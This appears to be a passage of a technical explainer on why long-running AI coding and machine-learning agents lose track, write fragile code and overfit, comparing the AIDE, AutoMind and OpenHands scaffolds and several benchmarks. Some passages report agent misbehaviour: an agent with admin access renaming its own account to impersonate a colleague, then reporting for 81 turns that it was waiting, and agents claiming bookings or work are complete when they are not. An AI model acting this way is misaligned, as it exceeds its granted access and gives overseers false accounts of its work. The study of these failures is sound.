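# Why AI agents lose track, write fragile code and generalise poorly in long software and machine learning tasks

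## What these agents do and the three ways their work fails

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop: it takes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, sees the result, and chooses the next action. Programmers use agents to repair bugs, write new software and build machine learning models, and a single job can take anywhere from a few dozen actions to several thousand. Three failures recur in jobs of that length. The agent may lose track, and a later step then ignores or contradicts an earlier decision. It may write fragile code, which passes its checks but is hard to build on. Its work may also generalise poorly, meaning that results that looked good during the run do not hold on new data or a different kind of task.

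Agents that are good at single steps can still fail in these ways. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 papers, starts from the observation that models which can solve research-level problems in one go still lose track of earlier decisions, or declare half-finished work done, when the job takes hours.

### The loop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is fairly typical. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, and the user's request. The model then generates a reply. If the reply contains a tool request, such as a command to run, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message that contains no tool request. That message ends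 the turn, whether or not the job is done.

The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the program around the model that builds the prompts, runs the actions and keeps the records. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model and the scaffold together, so a bad result may come from either.

A model's context is the text it can read when it chooses its next action, and this text has a maximum length. The model carries nothing else over from one call to the next. If a decision is no longer in the context, the agent can recover it only by looking it up, for instance by rereading a file. Hundreds of tool calls can fill the context, so past a certain length Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items that is meant to represent it. A decision made at step 3 may therefore reach step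 40 word for word, in summary, or not at all. Some scaffolds never accumulate the full history. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold of the same name for machine learning work, which shows the model a digest of earlier attempts instead.

A run's trajectory is the full record of its actions, results and stated reasons, in order. Anthropic distinguishes this from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a booking agent's trajectory can end with the agent saying the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation.

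### One project, three failures

In a hypothetical project, a hospital group gives an agent a table of 200,000 visits by 60,000 patients and asks for a program that predicts which patients will be back within thirty days. The group withholds the records of another 10,000 patients for a final test.

The agent loads the table and lists its columns. At step 3 it notices that many patients appear in several rows, and it splits the data by patient, with four fifths of the patients for training and the rest for validation (comparing its own attempts). This is a sound choice because a model can partly recognise patients whose other visits it trained on, and the final test will contain only patients it has not seen. Over the next three dozen steps the agent builds features (numbers computed from the raw records, such as visits in the past year), trains a series of models, and raises the validation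 score to 0.74.

At step 40, the agent rewrites the training script to make it faster, and the new version splits the table at random by row. Nothing crashes, and no message mentions the change. Visits by the same patient now appear in both the training and validation sets, so the validation score jumps to 0.83. The agent mistakes the jump for progress and keeps the script.

The finished code runs on this machine, but the script reads its features from a temporary file whose full path is hard-coded. If a colleague copies the project to another computer, the script will stop at the first line that needs the file. The training and prediction scripts also each contain a copy of the function that cleans up dates, so if she fixes a date bug in one copy, the other will still produce the old values.

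At step 62 the agent submits. On the 10,000 unseen patients its program scores 0.72.

### The failures defined

An agent loses track when one of its actions ignores or contradicts a decision, constraint or finding from earlier in the same run, and nothing in between gave it a reason to. If the agent had written at step 40 that it now thought splitting by patient was wrong, and then rerun its earlier comparisons on the new split, it would have changed its mind, perhaps wrongly, but not lost track. Chen and colleagues call the opposite property coherence, meaning that an agent's actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan. The definition of losing track applies whether the decision from step 3 had dropped out of the context or was still there in full.

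Code is fragile when it passes the checks that exist when it is written but makes later changes needlessly difficult or likely to break something. A change that breaks behaviour that worked before is called a regression. Fragility is hard to test for because it depends on what people will want next. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code-search program built around regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text. The program works until someone wants to search by the grammatical structure of the code, and then the whole design has to be replaced. No test of the first version would have exposed this weakness. Researchers therefore also measure the code itself, for instance how much of its complexity is in a few large functions (structural erosion) or how many of its lines are duplicated or wasteful (verbosity).

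Poor generalisation, where higher scores are better, has a simple measure:

generalisation gap = validation score − test score

In the hospital project, that difference is 0.83 − 0.72 = 0.11. A low test score alone does not show this failure. A program that scored 0.72 on both sets of patients would be mediocre, but its author would have known what to expect. The software counterpart is code that passes every test the agent could run but fails the ones it could not see.

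People use "generalisation" for both the gap and transfer, but the two are different. The gap concerns new data for the same task, such as other patients in the same table with the same question. Transfer concerns whether a method, a lesson or a level of performance survives a move to a different task, model or scaffold. An agent whose hospital scores hold up perfectly on new patients may still be of little use for classifying bird calls, and the lesson "split by patient" helps there only if the agent sees that recordings of one bird pose the same problem. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) tests transfer. Its research agents improve another agent's code using 36 command-line tasks, and the final test uses 53 tasks that they never worked on. All 89 tasks come from one collection, so the new tasks are still fairly similar to the old ones.

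### How one failure leads to another

The contradiction at step 40 produced most of the gap in the hospital project. If the agent had kept the split by patient, it would have expected a score of about 0.74 and got 0.72. Duplicated code can also cause contradictions and lower test scores. If two scripts each contain their own version of the split, editing one makes it contradict the other, even if the agent remembers its decision. If the agent corrects the date function only in the training script, the program computes features differently in training and on new patients, and the test score drops for a reason unrelated to overfitting. An inflated score also makes the mistake behind it harder to catch, because an agent that sees its scores rise has little reason to check for one.

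This makes it risky to sort failed runs into categories and count them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into seven categories but lets one run fall under several. According to the paper, an apparent planning error may stem from a constraint that the agent forgot. The sensible remedy is then to keep an explicit list of constraints, because more training in planning would not address the cause.

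*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses as its running example a real run in which one mistake also led to the next. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. Analysts often look for the decisive error, the mistake that in hindsight determined the outcome. Here one could argue for the renaming, the misdirected message, or the long wait without a check. In the hospital project, step 40 is the obvious candidate, though nothing looked wrong until step 62.

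### Long tasks and long runs

The chat run lasted 98 actions, far more than the task needed. Much reasoning about long tasks goes wrong because people confuse the number of steps a task requires with the number an agent takes.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* defines a task's required length as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, from searching and filtering by price to checking out. An agent that keeps failing at one part of a task takes more actions, but the required length stays the same. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

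Failing can make a run longer, so even if failed runs are longer than successful ones, length may not have caused the failures. To test whether length does harm, a researcher has to lengthen the task itself, either by inserting steps that no agent can skip or by joining several small tasks into one. The number of required steps is still only a rough guide to how hard a long task is, because some tasks, such as renaming a thousand unrelated files, don't require the agent to remember earlier steps. It is more useful to define a long-horizon task as one whose outcome depends on keeping and using information across many steps, as the hospital project depended on the split.

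Other definitions use human working time. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a collection of programming tasks, calls a task "long-horizon" if it could take a professional hours to days. Under any of these definitions, a long task is different from a long context, which is a property of the model, and from long-term memory, which is a property of the system around it. A scaffold can help a model with a short context complete a long task by summarising the work as it goes, though the summaries may omit important details.

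### The tests

Most of the evidence on the three failures comes from four kinds of test, and no one of them covers all three.

The usual test for machine learning work is *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. The agent gets the contest description, the data and up to 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. A grader scores the file on test data whose answers the agent never had, then ranks the result against the contest's human entrants. A checking tool tells the agent whether its file is valid but not how good it is, so the agent must judge that with a validation split it makes itself. If those validation scores are recorded, comparing them with the test scores gives the generalisation gap. The benchmark doesn't measure code quality, because the grader receives only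 predictions. The contests and their solutions are also public, so a good score may partly reflect material in the model's training data.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests how well agents repair existing software, using 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix. Its change must pass hidden tests, some for the fault itself and others for behaviour that already worked, so the benchmark catches regressions within a single repair. But the original fixes average only 33 changed lines, and the agent never has to build on its own earlier work. The tests also don't measure whether a project's maintainers would accept the change, which METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined by asking maintainers directly.

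The tests can also be at fault. Engineers screened the 500 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified subset by hand, yet one task still fails any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, which its description never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to drop the subset to such tests and to solutions that had leaked into training data, and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were also broken.

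Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work. Its current version has 89 handmade tasks, such as compiling a program, configuring a system or training a model. Each comes with a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a worked solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The benchmark can show whether an agent completes varied tasks from start to finish. It is weaker evidence of everyday competence because, as *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues, tasks in such benchmarks often differ from what developers do at a terminal. Unclear instructions cause failures here too. Anthropic describes agents failing because the tests looked for a script at a location that the task had not specified.

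In the remaining kind of test, the agent has to keep extending its own code. SlopCodeBench, by Orlanski and colleagues, has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent receives a new specification and the code it has already written, and hidden tests check the new features and all the old ones. The code-search program, for instance, begins with Python files only and must later handle five more languages, which is difficult if the agent wrote every function to assume Python. This is the most direct test of fragile code. It is less informative about losing track, because the agent starts every stage without the earlier conversation. If it contradicts an earlier decision, it had no access to the reasons for that decision unless it had written them into the files.

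## How AIDE, AutoMind and OpenHands carry work from step to step

How much an agent knows at step 40 about its earlier decisions depends largely on what its scaffold passes on, which varies a lot between scaffolds. AIDE shows the model one script and a digest of earlier attempts. AutoMind, a later system for the same kind of work, adds a written plan and advice from human competitors. OpenHands, a general-purpose programming agent, shows the model nearly the whole history until it gets too long. For each system, we can ask where the hospital project's decision to split the data by patient would be kept, and whether the model would see it again.

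### AIDE: a tree of complete scripts

AIDE treats a machine learning task as a search for the best program. Jiang and colleagues write the goal as

s* = argmax h(s), over all s in S

Here S is the set of all possible solutions, s is one of them (in practice a single Python file), and h(s) is its score on validation data. "Argmax" means the s with the largest h(s). If the score is an error, the goal is to find the s with the smallest h(s) instead.

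Nobody can try every possible program, so AIDE tries a limited number and keeps them in a tree. Each node holds one script and its score, and each branch leads from a script to a revised version of it. A run goes like this:

1. AIDE starts from an empty script.
2. The model receives a base script and a summary of the tree so far, and writes a new script.
3. AIDE runs the new script and records the score, or the error if it crashed.
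4. The new script joins the tree as a child of the one it came from.
5. A fixed rule picks the next base script, and the cycle repeats.
6. When the budget runs out, AIDE returns the script with the highest score.

AIDE uses ordinary code, without a language model, to pick the next base script. The code requests new drafts until there are enough, usually five. It then picks a crashed script to debug, provided the chain of repairs is not too long, and otherwise picks the best working script to improve. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that chooses at random between debugging and improving. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues set the debugging probability to 1, so AIDE always debugged a crashed script if it could, through a chain of up to 20 attempts.

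The model's instructions depend on the job. For a draft, it writes a short plan and then the whole program. For debugging, it gets the broken script and the error log. To improve a working script, it must make exactly one "atomic" change, such as adding a new kind of feature or switching to a different training procedure. This restriction makes the effect of each change easy to measure. If the hospital agent changed its features and its classifier together and the score rose by 0.02, there would be no way to tell which change to keep.

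A summary replaces the full history, so the prompt grows much more slowly than a complete record of commands and outputs would. The summary contains each attempt's main idea and score, any settings the script tried, and debugging hints, such as a note that two arrays had mismatched shapes. Each prompt also includes a short preview of the data with the number of rows and the column names.

### Why each script stands alone, and what that gives up

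Many agents treat everything that has happened so far as the state of the task. Jiang and colleagues object that this gives the agent no principled way to break a problem down, even when the problem has an obvious structure, and that the prompt keeps growing until it fills the context. They prefer a "stateless" objective, where a script's score depends only on the script and not on how the agent arrived at it. AIDE can then compare script 7 directly with script 200, return to an old branch at any time, and drop a bad experiment without undoing it.

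This does protect against one way of losing track. In the hospital project, the split by patient is a line of code in the script, so whenever AIDE improves that script, the model's input includes the line itself, however many steps ago it first appeared.

But the script doesn't necessarily contain the reason for the line. If the model rewrites the script to make it faster and splits the table by row, the prompt may contain nothing that shows this is a mistake. Because the search rule favours the higher score, 0.83 over 0.74, the faulty script then becomes the best node, the base for later improvements, and very likely the final answer.

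The score h(s) is comparable between scripts only if they all measure the same thing, but in AIDE each script contains its own evaluation code. An engineer in the study by Wang, Chen and colleagues asked for a particular measure on the validation data, but some scripts computed it on the training data, and others got the calculation wrong and still printed a number. The paper's simple remedy is for the user to supply the scoring code.

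AIDE also loses information about its failures. In one run on a house-price prediction contest, two of the first drafts crashed because the XGBoost library was not installed. AIDE repaired both by switching to another library. The prompt for improvements did not include these crashes, so three later attempts to improve a working script switched to XGBoost or a similar library and crashed too. In another case, the fix for one bug introduced a second, and the fix for the second brought back the first. Jiang and colleagues say the summary includes debugging hints, but the debugging prompt in these runs covered only the broken parent script.

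Successful scripts can lead to wasted work too. In one tree, AIDE tried seven times in a row to improve script 22 and got functionally identical code each time. MLE-bench lets a single script run for up to nine hours, so repeats can waste a lot of time. They happen partly because the rule is greedy and keeps returning to the best script even when nothing built on it does better. The scores in that part of the tree ranged only from 0.121 to 0.124, so the best script may have been ahead by luck. The engineers tried choosing scripts at random instead, favouring those with high scores, and this led to better solutions in some applications.

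All of this comes from case studies. Wang, Chen and colleagues collected 100 runs on the house-price contest, using five unnamed models from early 2025, but did not count how many runs contained a repeated bug. Their examples show that AIDE's design allows these failures, but not how common they are.

The larger drawback of AIDE's design is that it handles work poorly when the work doesn't fit into one file or one change. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tested AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview on seven AI research tasks and compared it with human experts. Jiang and colleagues recount that AIDE was ahead on average within the first six hours, and on one task it wrote a faster routine for a graphics processor than any of nine experts. That task suited AIDE because it involved a small piece of code and a clear score. AIDE did worse when the codebase was larger or when a single improvement took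 several rounds of interaction. When asked to build an agent for programming contests in the language Rust, it tended to repeat small local patches, and over longer periods the humans caught up.

One likely reason is that an atomic change has to improve the score immediately. Suppose the hospital model would benefit from a different architecture, but only after the agent had rearranged the features, and the rearrangement alone lowers the score. AIDE would record the rearranged script as worse and return to the old one. It would find the better design only if the language model made both changes at once, which its instructions forbid, or if a new draft happened to start with that design.

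The objective, h(s), doesn't reward tidy code either, because a clean script and a messy one that make identical predictions get the same score. Jiang and colleagues measured the complexity of AIDE's scripts over successive steps with GPT-4 Turbo and found that it dipped slightly at first and then rose fairly steadily. They suggest that some of the increase may reflect added functionality, which could well be true.

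### AutoMind: plans, advice and checked substeps

*AutoMind* (Luo, Ou and colleagues, 2026) keeps AIDE's tree and its goal of the highest validation score, but changes what goes into the tree. Each node holds a written plan, the code, the output from running it, and the score.

AutoMind also has a library of expert knowledge, which contains 3,237 forum posts with solutions to 455 Kaggle contests, along with recent papers from leading conferences and journals. AutoMind labels each contest by type, looks up matching entries, and removes any solution to the contest it is working on. It gives the model relevant papers for drafting a solution and competitors' tricks for improving one. For the hospital project, the library might supply the general advice to keep each patient's visits together, but it would not record that the agent had already decided to do so.

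AutoMind is slightly less greedy than AIDE. It begins with five drafts, then repairs crashed scripts, giving up on a branch after five levels of repair. When there is nothing left to repair, it improves the best solution with probability 0.8, and otherwise picks a working solution at random. With ten working solutions, it picks the best one 82% of the time (0.8 + 0.2/10) and each of the others 2% of the time, so a search stuck on one script has a small chance of moving to another.

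AutoMind separates planning from coding, which is the biggest difference between the agents when it comes to losing track. To improve a solution, one model call receives the old plan, code and output, and notes on earlier attempts it should avoid repeating, then writes a new plan. A separate call writes the program from the task description, an analysis of the data and the new plan. Because this second call doesn't receive the old plan or code, the planning prompt bans phrases such as "the same as before" and tells the model to restate every detail that should be kept.

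In the hospital project, then, the split by patient carries over only if the planner copies it into each new plan. If the planner leaves it out once, the coder has to choose its own split. The prompt requires the planner to keep the evaluation metric exactly the same, which should prevent some of the scoring errors seen with AIDE, but the agent could still compute that metric on different patients.

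AutoMind has less context when it plans a repair. The planner receives only the crashed solution, without the notes on earlier attempts, so AutoMind could fall into the same cycle of bugs as AIDE.

Once AutoMind has a plan, a model rates the complexity of the task and the plan from 1 to 5. If the score is 3.5 or lower, the model writes the whole program in one pass. If it is higher, AutoMind breaks the plan into substeps. For each substep, the model writes code, and the scaffold checks that it is valid Python and then runs it. If there is an error, the model gets the message and tries again. After too many failures, AutoMind abandons the plan. AutoMind usually works in substeps on harder tasks, and 12 of the 15 contests in the main test had average scores above 3.5.

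The substeps catch a crash close to where it starts. A bug in loading the data shows up before the model has written 300 more lines that depend on it. However, the check on each substep is mostly whether the code runs, so a wrong decision that doesn't crash, such as splitting the hospital table by row, can pass. The prompts for later substeps then tell the model not to modify that code, which makes the mistake harder to correct within that program.

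### How much the substeps help

Luo and colleagues measured the value of the substeps by making AutoMind write every program in one pass. The win rate, the share of human contestants that the agent beat, fell by 13.2%. The valid rate, the share of the agent's solutions that produced a valid submission, fell by 27.6%.

These are probably percentage points. The same experiment reports an 11.8% fall in the win rate for AutoMind without its library, and the main results for those contests show a fall from 33% to 21%, or 12 points. If the one-pass figure is also in percentage points, the win rate fell substantially, from about 33% to about 20%. The valid rate fell even further, so much of the benefit seems to come from producing programs that work at all.

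The experiment was small, though, covering only the five medium-difficulty contests, with three runs of each and a single model, DeepSeek-V3. The full test had only 15 of MLE-bench's 75 contests, chosen after Luo and colleagues removed any in which the previous best system could not produce a valid submission. No version always used substeps, and four of the five contests had average complexity scores above the threshold anyway. The result supports checking code in pieces, but it can't show that the complexity score is a good way to decide when to do so.

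Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's limited ability to write a complex program in one go. If so, a stronger model should gain less from the substeps, because it would make fewer of the errors they catch.

With DeepSeek-V3, the full AutoMind system beat 41% of human contestants on average over the 15 contests, against 36% for AIDE with the same model. AutoMind differs from AIDE in its library, selection rule and coding method, so it is hard to tell from this comparison which of them helped.

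### OpenHands: one growing history

At each step, an OpenHands agent works from the event stream, which *OpenHands* (2024) defines as a chronological collection of past actions and observations, including messages from the user. OpenHands has no tree of solutions and no score to maximise. The agent changes files in a workspace as it goes, so an earlier version of a script is lost unless the agent saved a copy or used version control.

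This suits work on a large codebase much better than a single script does. The agent can spend ten steps reading files before it changes anything, and can make improvements that take several edits. The history also contains the reasons the model gave for its actions. In the hospital project, the model at step 40 could read both the split by patient and the explanation for it.

The developers rebuilt OpenHands in 2025. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the new version records every event in a log that the software can add to but never edit. If the program crashes, it can reload the log and continue from the last event. Before each call to the model, OpenHands uses the log to assemble a new, separate input.

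A growing history is expensive because the scaffold has to send it again with every call. If each step adds one unit of text, step n sends n units, and a run of N steps sends N(N + 1)/2 in total. That is 5,050 units for 100 steps and 20,100 for 200, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the text sent. Caching reduces the cost because the model's provider can reuse its work on the unchanged part of a prompt. Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared seven systems in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* and found that OpenHands used the most tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), though caching offset some of the expense.

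### Condensing the history

When the history gets too long, OpenHands condenses it. The default method, described in OpenHands' *Condenser*, starts when there are more than 120 events. It keeps the first four, which are usually the system's instructions and the opening messages, and the most recent 55. A language model, often a cheaper one than the agent uses, summarises everything in between. This leaves about 60 events, and the history then grows until it passes 120 again. OpenHands can also condense early if the model returns an error because the prompt is too long.

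Smith (2025) writes in *OpenHands Context Condensensation for More Efficient AI Agents* that the summary concentrates on the user's goals, the agent's progress and the remaining work. For software tasks, it also covers important files and failing tests. Smith's list doesn't mention the reasons for earlier choices or the options the agent rejected, though a summary may include them. Without this information, someone could reverse a decision by accident.

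In the hospital project, each step adds about two events, an action and its result, so condensation would start at around step 60, when the history reaches 120 events. The agent changed the split at step 40, when the model would still have had the decision from step 3 in full. Condensation on the default settings therefore could not explain that mistake, unless some very long outputs had filled the context earlier.

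Many benchmark runs also end before condensation begins. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues replayed 433 OpenHands runs on SWE-bench Verified. The runs averaged 92 events, and the longest had 358.

In a run of 1,000 steps, OpenHands would condense its history about 31 times. In the 2025 version of the method, each new summary covered all the previous summaries and the newly removed events, so an early decision lasted only if every rewrite kept it. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of dropping the split by patient, the chance that all 31 would keep it would be 0.99 to the power of 31, or about 73%. The real risk could be higher or lower, since a detail that has reached one summary may be more likely to reach the next.

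OpenHands keeps the removed events in its log, so an engineer investigating a failed run can find exactly what the agent decided at step 3, even though the model's later prompts no longer contain it. OpenHands includes standing instructions in every prompt, so a rule such as "always split by patient" is less likely to be lost if the user writes it in the project's instruction file than if the agent decides on it during the run.

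### Does condensing do any harm?

Smith compared OpenHands with and without condensation on part of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 54% of the tasks with condensation and 53% without, and condensation eventually cut the cost per step by more than half. This is good evidence that condensation saves money, but weaker evidence that it is harmless on long projects, because repairing a single bug rarely depends on a decision from hundreds of steps earlier.

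OpenHands' developer guide, *Context Condenser*, still lists the method as the default. But a more recent study, *Evaluating Memory Condensation Strategies for Coding Agents in Data-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Chintalapati, Raskar and colleagues, 2026), found no saving from it. The researchers ran OpenHands with GPT-4o on 60 data-analysis tasks under eight settings, one of which left the history unchanged. In each task, the agent had to study a dataset and propose a hypothesis, which another model call compared with the published finding.

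None of the methods significantly changed the quality of the hypotheses. The average score was 0.591 out of 1 with the full history, and with the other methods it ranged from 0.559 for dropping older events to 0.637 for writing summaries. With only 60 tasks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Token use differed more clearly. The three methods that used a language model to condense the history needed between 24% and 94% more tokens than no condensation. Condensing itself used some of those tokens, but the agents also took longer, averaging 9.0 events per task with the full history, 13.3 with ordinary summaries, and 17.6 when a model chose which events to keep. Chintalapati and colleagues attribute the delays to agents losing information they needed and retrying approaches that had already failed. AIDE's trees show the same kind of repetition, though AIDE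 is a very different scaffold.

The two tests conflict less than they seem to. The data-analysis tasks were tiny, at 5 to 22 events each, and the experimenters lowered the threshold from 120 events to 8 so that condensation would happen at all. An agent on such a short task finishes before the shorter history can save much to offset the overhead of summarising. Smith's agents had more steps in which to offset it. Neither test covers a project of a thousand steps, where condensation is hardest to avoid and the summaries have the most information to preserve.

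The method that used the fewest tokens in the newer test was also one of the simplest. It kept every action and the five latest command outputs, but replaced older outputs with a short placeholder. It used 8.6% fewer tokens than the full history, and its quality score of 0.572 was not significantly different from the baseline. There is a good case for using it in work like the hospital project, where the decision to split by patient takes up a sentence and most of the bulk is printed tables and training logs. However, the agent may lose a finding that appears only in an older output, for instance if it saw that patients had several rows but never wrote that down.

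The condensation code can also fail. During a 15-day trial of the rebuilt system with real users, about 30 in every 1,000 conversations had an error in OpenHands' own code. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues traced most of these errors to a condensation bug that they have since fixed. The old system had 78 errors per 1,000 conversations, mainly from the connections between its parts.

### The 2024 comparison on MLE-bench

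In the original MLE-bench experiments, Chan and colleagues ran both AIDE and OpenHands with GPT-4o on all 75 contests. The results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o is far behind current models, but they offer a rare comparison of the same model in two very different scaffolds.

| Result with GPT-4o, 2024 | AIDE | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that earned a medal | 8.7% | 4.4% |
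| Attempts with a valid submission | 54.9% | 52.0% |
| Attempts that beat the median human | 14.4% | 7.1% |

AIDE and OpenHands produced valid submissions about equally often, and the small difference is within the margin of error. But about 16% of AIDE's valid submissions earned a medal, compared with 8% of OpenHands'.

The gap between AIDE and OpenHands has a simpler explanation than AIDE's tree. Chan and colleagues found that OpenHands often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, even though its instructions were to keep improving for the full 24 hours. The model in AIDE couldn't stop early, because the outer loop kept prompting it for better solutions until it reached the time limit or the maximum number of solutions. A rule against stopping might have closed some of the gap without any change to OpenHands's memory.

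AIDE was also more closely tailored to the contests than OpenHands. It was built for Kaggle, and the experimenters adjusted it further, for example by treating any script that failed to produce a submission file as broken. They changed OpenHands' computing environment but not its tools or behaviour. The OpenHands figures are also less precise, because it had only three runs per contest compared with AIDE's 36. The comparison is good evidence that the scaffold mattered a great deal in 2024, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from what each scaffold remembers and how much came from persistence and tuning.

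### What each design protects and exposes

| Scaffold | What it protects | What it exposes | Where the split by patient would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Every script and its score; the best script, whatever happens in later experiments | Reasons for choices; lessons from crashes; improvements that need several changes or files; the whole search, if one script computes its score wrongly | In the code of the current script |
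| AutoMind | The same tree, with written plans; early parts of a program, which must run before later parts build on them | Details that the planner fails to restate; lessons from earlier crashes during repairs; wrong decisions that run without an error | In the current plan, if the planner copied it |
| OpenHands | Actions and stated reasons, in order and in full, until the history is too long; a complete log for engineers | Older details each time it condenses the history; earlier versions of files; unfinished work, if the model stops too soon | In the history at first, then in the summary if it survives, and in the script until the agent edits it |

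## Four explanations of the failures and what each predicts

A scaffold can keep the decision to split the data by patient in the model's context, and the agent may still violate it. Researchers attribute failures like this to four different causes: the model's error rate, the scaffold that puts the model in charge, the incomplete checks that agents work towards, or the way people measure the results. These explanations lead to different remedies. If errors simply accumulate, a developer could wait for a better model, but waiting would be a poor choice if the scoring is broken.

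### Small errors accumulate

The simplest explanation is that a long task gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small gain in accuracy on each step can greatly increase the length of task an agent can finish. If one wrong step ruins the task, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 690 steps. Tests made of short questions would show less than one percentage point of progress, even though the agent could handle tasks ten times as long. The paper argues that, because employers often pay for people's time, the length of task a model can finish may be a better indicator of its economic value than its score on short questions.

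Sinha and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that models cannot really reason, which other researchers drew from models that solved short versions of a puzzle but failed long ones. A model that follows the right procedure for many steps evidently knows the procedure. They therefore separate planning, which means deciding what steps to take, from execution, which means carrying them out. In their main experiment, they gave models the whole plan and all the facts, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. The models still went wrong as the task went on. The hospital agent likewise knew how to split a table by patient, because it had done so at step 3, and on this explanation its failure to do so at step 40 was a failure of execution.

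The arithmetic assumes that every step has the same chance of failing, whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. In the same paper, Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption was wrong, because models made more mistakes when the context already contained their earlier ones. They call this effect self-conditioning. It persisted in larger models but not in reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Better models may therefore still solve the problem, though size alone won't. Removing the earlier answers from the context also helped the models that did not reason first. That is a change to the scaffold, so the result also supports the rival explanation that the scaffold is at fault.

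The second assumption matters because an agent that can recover doesn't need to be right every time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed this mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools. If the hospital agent had adapted to its mistake, by finding the jump to 0.83 suspicious and tracing it to the new split, the slip at step 40 would have set it back a few minutes.

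Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed runs. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by an early version of GPT-4 but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Failures from giving up too soon rose from 8 to 16. The counts aren't directly comparable because o1 failed on harder tasks, but they suggest that models got better at recovering.

Kwa and colleagues leave open whether greater reliability would fix every failure. They found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, although performance was improving at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. They also warn that real work is rarely scored automatically, so progress on their tests may not carry over. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also mentions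 both progress and measurement problems, adding that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

A researcher could measure how often an agent gets each step right on its own, then join the steps into one task. If the agent fails the long task more often than those success rates imply, accumulated single-step errors don't fully explain the failures, and the length of the task must be adding to them. Accumulation would look even weaker as an explanation if new models made far fewer mistakes on single steps but still started failing at the same task length.

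Fragile code is harder to explain this way, and neither Sinha and colleagues nor Kwa and colleagues explain it. Both copies of the hospital project's date function worked when the agent wrote them. Even if a duplicated function counts as a small error, a model could stop making the errors that tests catch and still copy functions.

### The scaffold gives the model the wrong job

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, accept that errors compound but deny that a stronger model would fix this. They separate an agent's deterministic work, such as repeating a step eight times or running a check before saving a file, from work that calls for judgement, such as summarising a page or writing a function. Deterministic work has to happen exactly as specified, and ordinary code does it perfectly. Work that calls for judgement has many acceptable results. A language model draws its output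 from a probability distribution, which suits judgement but means it will sometimes choose the wrong next step. Most scaffolds, including OpenHands, leave both kinds of work to the model, which Qi and colleagues call a category error.

Their example is an agent that has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A model in charge of this job may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth, or stop early. A better model would make these mistakes less often, but a three-line loop would prevent them by visiting all eight pages every time and calling the model only for the summaries.

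The same reasoning applies to rules, which a scaffold can't enforce if it controls the model only through its prompt. One of the agents that Qi and colleagues built has a long list of instructions, such as running the linter (a program that flags suspect code) before each commit and changing at most three files at a time. They say that as such a list grows, the model tends to stop following the procedural rules before the rules about naming. To run the linter at the right moment, the agent has to keep track of its place in the job, and a model that directs its own work can get this wrong.

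Putting the model in charge also fills up the context, because the model needs the history to work out what it has already done. The scaffold must then condense that history, which loses information. Qi and colleagues add that models reason less well over long prompts even before they reach the context limit.

They would have a program run the workflow and call the model like any other function. Each call would receive the chain of calls that led to it, plus short summaries of finished work nearby. In the hospital project, the program would split the table by patient once and pass the same two sets to every training run. One model call might propose a feature and another write the code for it. Neither call would need the previous forty steps or be able to change the split.

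Qi and colleagues consider several milder remedies and reject them all:

- A larger context window postpones the overflow without preventing it.
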